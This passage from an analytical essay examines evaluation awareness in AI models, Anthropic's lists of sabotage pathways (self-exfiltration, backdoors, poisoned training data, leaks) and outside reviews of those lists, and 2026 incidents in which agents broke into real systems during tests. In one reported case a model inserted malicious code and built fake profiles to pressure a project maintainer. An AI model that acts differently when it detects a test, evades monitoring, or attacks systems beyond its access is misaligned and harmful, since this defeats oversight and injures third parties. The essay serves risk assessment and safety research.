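Other findings suggest the opposite. The six models in the OpenAI study were supposed to respect warnings, but they did so 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. When they correctly guessed what the test was for, they succeeded in 61.3% of trials, compared with only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026)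 cites experiments in which researchers added statements about being tested to models' reasoning or removed them, with at most a small effect on the answers.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable check, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own measurements. Anthropic has therefore also examined models' internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong, 2026), cheema objects that the company does not report whether the effect made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because without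 that information nobody can correct the audit results for the effect.

### How evaluators respond

The most common response is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied Petri's auditor with instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Its transcripts then passed for real ones in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The models did not cheat significantly more or less often, which suggests that the obvious artificiality of the earlier tests had little effect on cheating.

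Replayed conversations are harder to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues used three measures of how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test. On each, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Coding work is more difficult to replay because the simulated tools have to return what the real ones would have. When the researchers supplied the simulation with the original code, records of past tool responses and other aids, another model could no longer reliably distinguish simulated work from real work.

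OpenAI warns that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep measuring how realistic their tests seem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that estimates how easily models recognise a given test. Developers can use it to find and replace the most recognisable tests before relying on their results.

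Evaluators can also adjust a model's internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators can use this method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. The method may also work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

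If none of this works, evaluators can decline to give a verdict. One outside evaluator declined because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. The developer then has no result, but an entry marked "not established" will not mislead later readers the way a clean pass would.

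## How AI developers list and rule out pathways to catastrophe

After testing a model, a developer has to decide which pathways to catastrophe it can rule out. Anthropic has published its reasoning in a series of reports since October 2025. Each report lists pathways, so outsiders can compare what the company kept, dropped and assumed.

### The nine pathways of 2025

In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed "sabotage risk". This is the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report left out harm in which people's deliberate actions play a central part. It named nine pathways:

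1. Deliberately poor work on safety research, spread over many tasks
2. Targeted sabotage of safety research
3. Backdoors, or hidden weaknesses in code, that later misaligned models could use
4. Poisoned training data that gives later models the wrong goals
5. Leaks of confidential information that damage the developer
6. Self-exfiltration, in which the model copies itself to an outside server and operates there
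7. A lasting, unauthorised copy of the model inside the developer's own systems
8. Sabotage of research at other AI developers
9. Sabotage of decisions in major governments

These are intermediate events, not catastrophes in themselves. Anthropic chose them because it expected nearly all the risk within its scope to pass through one of them or something similar.

For each pathway, Anthropic judged how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. It then graded the factors that made the pathway unlikely. Three of the rows were:

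| Pathway | Misbehaviour needed | Model's lack of inclination | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other moderate or strong factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak | Staff depend little on AI for this research |
| Self-exfiltration | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes; security around the model; limits on what it could do alone |
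| Leaks | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak | None |

The second column matters because the report relies on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next. The first two claims make pathways that need complex actions less worrying, and the third does the same for pathways that need frequent actions, but a single leak needs neither. Anthropic called leaks the least well mitigated pathway and the most likely to cause a significant incident, though it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

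One piece of evidence about leaks comes from a small test in which Anthropic put Opus 4 in 11 scenarios with signs of serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, running each scenario ten times. The model never leaked anything. If the 110 runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate would be about 3/110, or 2.7%. If the outcome depended mainly on the scenario, there were effectively only 11 trials, and the limit would be about 24%. Anthropic accepted that its methods were far from able to rule out rare leaks.

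Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" and gave no probability, because its staff did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. It listed circumstances that would call this conclusion into doubt, much like the "reopen if" row in a good exclusion record. One was a new model whose reasoning had improved by at least three months' worth of progress at the early-2025 rate. Another was a deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing. By the time Anthropic finalised the report, it had released two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that fell outside these conditions.

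### Whether nine cases can stand for the rest

Anthropic called the nine pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophe overall. The choice is sound only if each pathway covers the others in its group, as each of the Yucca Mountain team's representative fuels had to.

Later in the report, Anthropic wrote that it was not arguing that its list was sufficient. It said it aimed to make a narrower claim, that the same evidence could be used to argue that any severe sabotage pathway had been largely mitigated. This claim is hardly narrower, since it covers pathways that nobody has named. It holds for an unlisted pathway only if that pathway requires the model to do something that the evidence shows the model cannot or will not do.

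Sorting the pathways by Anthropic's two ratings shows where the evidence is thin. One pathway, research at other developers, is missing from this grid because Anthropic rated its demands as "varied":

| | Simple actions | Moderately complex | Highly complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | Leaks | – | Targeted sabotage; backdoors; self-exfiltration |
| **Moderately frequent** | – | Poisoned training data | Unauthorised internal copy |
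| **Frequent** | Poor safety research | Government decisions | – |

The empty box at the bottom right is little cause for concern, because an unlisted pathway there would require the model to repeatedly do difficult things without being noticed. The general claims give the least reassurance at the top left, where leaks were the only entry.

### The entry on leaks disappears

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that listed eight pathways and no longer included the entry on leaks. Anthropic listed the same eight in a broader risk report that month.

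The Opus 4.6 report was a precaution. On the page that records changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that the model had not crossed the capability threshold that made such an analysis compulsory. But ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked, so it had promised a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

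The pilot report suggests two possible reasons for dropping leaks. Leaks were the pathway furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. Including them also depended on Anthropic's assumption that its work makes an AI catastrophe less likely, because a leak would do harm mainly by weakening the company. Someone who thinks Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race would reject that assumption and might not count a leak as a step towards catastrophe.

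Both arguments are about the consequences of a leak, and neither gives a reason to think one is less likely. Both February reports also have a section headed "Other pathways", so the removal of the numbered entry does not mean that nobody considered leaks. Still, the reason for a removal like this should be recorded alongside it, as in the Yucca Mountain team's log of changes. Without the entry, the list has no case in the box where Anthropic's general evidence was weakest, and a developer working through the list has less reason to look for other cases like it.

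### The claim that little is missing

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further than the pilot. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It keeps the eight pathways and divides the risk from misalignment into three parts:

total risk = risk through listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

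The first two parts concern accidental misalignment, and the third concerns misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced deliberately. The second part serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for scenarios not on the list. Anthropic assesses it under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is unusually bold for this kind of work.

Anthropic judges the risk from unlisted pathways to be low. It argues, roughly, that its staff have thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways are the important ones they found, and that there is a good case against each. This argument takes up about two pages, while the claims about the listed pathways take up about 36. The section discusses its limitations under four headings, none of which is about a missing pathway. One is about the chance that models recognise tests more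 often than the company believes.

The imbalance matters because of how the parts add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that "very low" means a chance of 1 in 100,000 and "low" means 1 in 10,000. Anthropic argues that the risk through listed pathways is very low, and that each of the other two parts is low:

0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.00021

About 95% of the total then comes from the two parts with the shortest arguments, so more work on the eight pathways could barely reduce it. The real labels have no numbers, so nobody can calculate the real total, but it cannot be lower than its largest part.

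According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In April, Anthropic had rated the risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models.

### What a critic made of it

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Anthropic's August report for disclosing problems the company could have kept private. He called its list of eight pathways useful and necessary but rejected the claim that it was sufficient, objecting to treating a case against those eight as a case against everything else.

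His best argument borrows an idea from machine learning. Researchers test a model on examples it did not see in training, because good results on familiar examples are a poor guide to results on new ones. Anthropic's staff knew the eight pathways while they were designing safeguards and writing the case against each, so their success with those eight is weak evidence about a ninth. The evidence would be stronger if someone else had drawn up a separate list and the existing safeguards had also covered that.

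He also found the ratings inconsistent. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", yet it rated the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low". Elsewhere in the report, it retrospectively raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low". As he read it, the case on engineered misalignment relies partly on the claim that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. He pointed out that someone could plant a flaw for a modest purpose and get a much worse result. He was inclined to rate the overall risk as "medium", though he agreed that catastrophe in the near term was unlikely.

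Anthropic estimates the risk from the listed pathways by multiplying the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. As thezvi says, this formula is true by definition and helps only if somebody can measure its terms. For unlisted pathways, the share that safeguards would fail to prevent is the hardest term to measure, because nobody can check a safeguard against an unnamed threat.

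The critics have the stronger argument about whether the list is complete, but that does not make the overall rating wrong. The pilot report argues that a model that cannot carry out difficult plans without leaving evidence is less dangerous on many unlisted pathways as well as the listed ones. This is a better reason to accept the rating than how carefully people thought about the list. But it does not cover harm that a model can do openly if nobody is looking.

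### What outside reviewers accepted and disputed

Anthropic asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. It also agreed that low risk on all nine indicated low sabotage risk overall, and had no significant criticism of the reasoning for that step.

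METR's endorsement is the strongest outside support for Anthropic's lists, but it has two limits. METR endorsed nine pathways, including leaks, so its verdict does not necessarily apply to a list of eight. It was also assessing a list that Anthropic had drawn up, and in the experiment with the car that would not start, people who read a finished list easily overlooked what was missing. It would have been a better test if METR had compiled its own list before seeing Anthropic's.

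METR objected mainly to the general claims. It thought the statement that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning was too vague about which tasks it covered, and did not hold for simple thoughts about misaligned goals or being tested. A model might act on such thoughts "instinctively", without writing anything down. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and still agreed that the risk was very low. It also disputed Anthropic's view that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, arguing that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

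An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms of the report. The published review contains 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic revised the report to address some of the problems. METR saw the report's unredacted text and internal evidence, and judged the redactions reasonable.

METR has been more critical of Anthropic's analysis of another danger, that AI systems will speed up research faster than people can manage. In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those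 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation.

If METR is right about the threshold, that also affects the list of pathways. In 2025, one reason not to worry about deliberately poor safety research was that people took part in every critical piece of it. Anthropic expected that protection to weaken as it automated more of the work. A pathway ruled out because people take part has to be reconsidered each time the company hands more research to its models.

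The August section on misalignment had a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up METR's position in October as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

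Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, several AI agents broke into real computer systems during testing. These incidents are a rare chance to compare the lists with outside evidence.

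Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in released versions.

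A fifth case came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute's testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model used it to take a series of unauthorised actions. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes the worst of them. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project to solve the test, and created fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring the project.

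During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

None of the eight pathways clearly covers any of these events. Even the nearest entries, as the pilot report describes them, concern something else:

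| Incident | Nearest entry | What that entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter outside systems in four tests | Self-exfiltration | A model copies itself to another server and keeps itself running there |
| Mythos 5 tries to insert malicious code into a public project | Backdoors in code | A model weakens its developer's own systems to help later models |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Sabotage at other AI developers | A model undermines an organisation whose staff are using it for research |

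The entry on leaks would not have covered these incidents either. In nearly every entry, the model harms an organisation that has chosen to use it, but the organisations in these incidents had given the models no access.

### Whether the list should have covered them

Anthropic can reply that it was listing pathways to catastrophe, and that none of these incidents came close to one. Its list also excludes honest mistakes. According to thezvi, the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement.

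The first reply is weak because the entries on the list are not catastrophes either. Anthropic chose them as intermediate events that could create the conditions for one, and breaking into other organisations' computers could do that as easily as leaking the developer's documents. Anthropic also raised its overall rating because of the incidents, so it evidently thought they were relevant to the risk.

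The reply about honest mistakes is more serious, since no list can cover everything and a narrow scope allows more careful analysis. But it is not clear that all the incidents were honest mistakes. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. A second letter from the Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's account that the model correctly recognised this would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself it was still in a simulation. That could be an error of judgement, or a sign that the model gave too much weight to finishing the task. A hazard catalogue would not need to settle which, because it would list the event either way.

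thezvi makes a similar point about Hugging Face. Anthropic's pathways mostly describe a model that does harm on purpose, whereas he saw mainly incidental harm, caused by agents that were after something else. He thought a threat model that leaves this out was missing the kind of misalignment that had just occurred.

Engineers' methods could have produced the entry without any theory of the model's motives. An analyst using STPA would have considered how the model might act on false information, such as a mistaken belief that the network was closed. Kletz's advice to consider every fault in each operating mode would have led to a similar entry, because testing is an operating mode in which the model is encouraged to attack things and has fewer safeguards than usual. The entry might read: "During a test, a model attacks a real system that it mistakes for part of the exercise." The safeguard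 would be the test's isolation, and the analyst would then ask what happens if that isolation fails.

Whether the entry counts as catastrophic depends on how much damage such an attack could do. The configuration mistake did not limit the models to low-stakes targets, so a developer could exclude the entry as low-consequence only with evidence of some other limit, such as the models' capabilities or how quickly somebody would have stopped them.

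Anthropic was slow to notice incidents in its own tests. It began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and by then an intrusion from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across those in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The models had not hidden anything, since the evidence was in the transcripts. The case against several of the listed pathways depends on the claim that the developer would have noticed, and these delays weaken that claim.

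Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about the number of break-ins, but four known cases are too few to test the search well. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

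### Making the case earlier

The pilot report was in effect a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and Anthropic called it one in a footnote. It appeared months after people had begun to use the model. The August report was also retrospective and covered models that existed a month earlier. Even a safety case written for release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins, because they happened during testing, which a developer normally does before release.

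Anthropic now reviews models before its own staff use them widely. According to thezvi, Anthropic began with a limited deployment of Model 2 in places with better controls. The review is much shorter than a full risk report and consists mainly of discussions among the people responsible. Most of its evidence comes from versions of the model saved earlier in training, so it has the same weakness as Shell's catalyst tests, which were also out of date. thezvi thinks the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, because that use may pose the greatest danger.

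A safety case for training itself could not use most of the evidence in these reports. The arguments about Opus 4 depend on what the finished model could do and how it behaved, which cannot be tested before training. The developer would have to argue from the conditions of training: what the model can reach, who can stop the run, and what happens if the isolation fails. Most of these are ordinary engineering questions. Before the first run, a team could work through them with a HAZOP or an STPA and test the isolation by trying to connect to the internet from inside the training environment.
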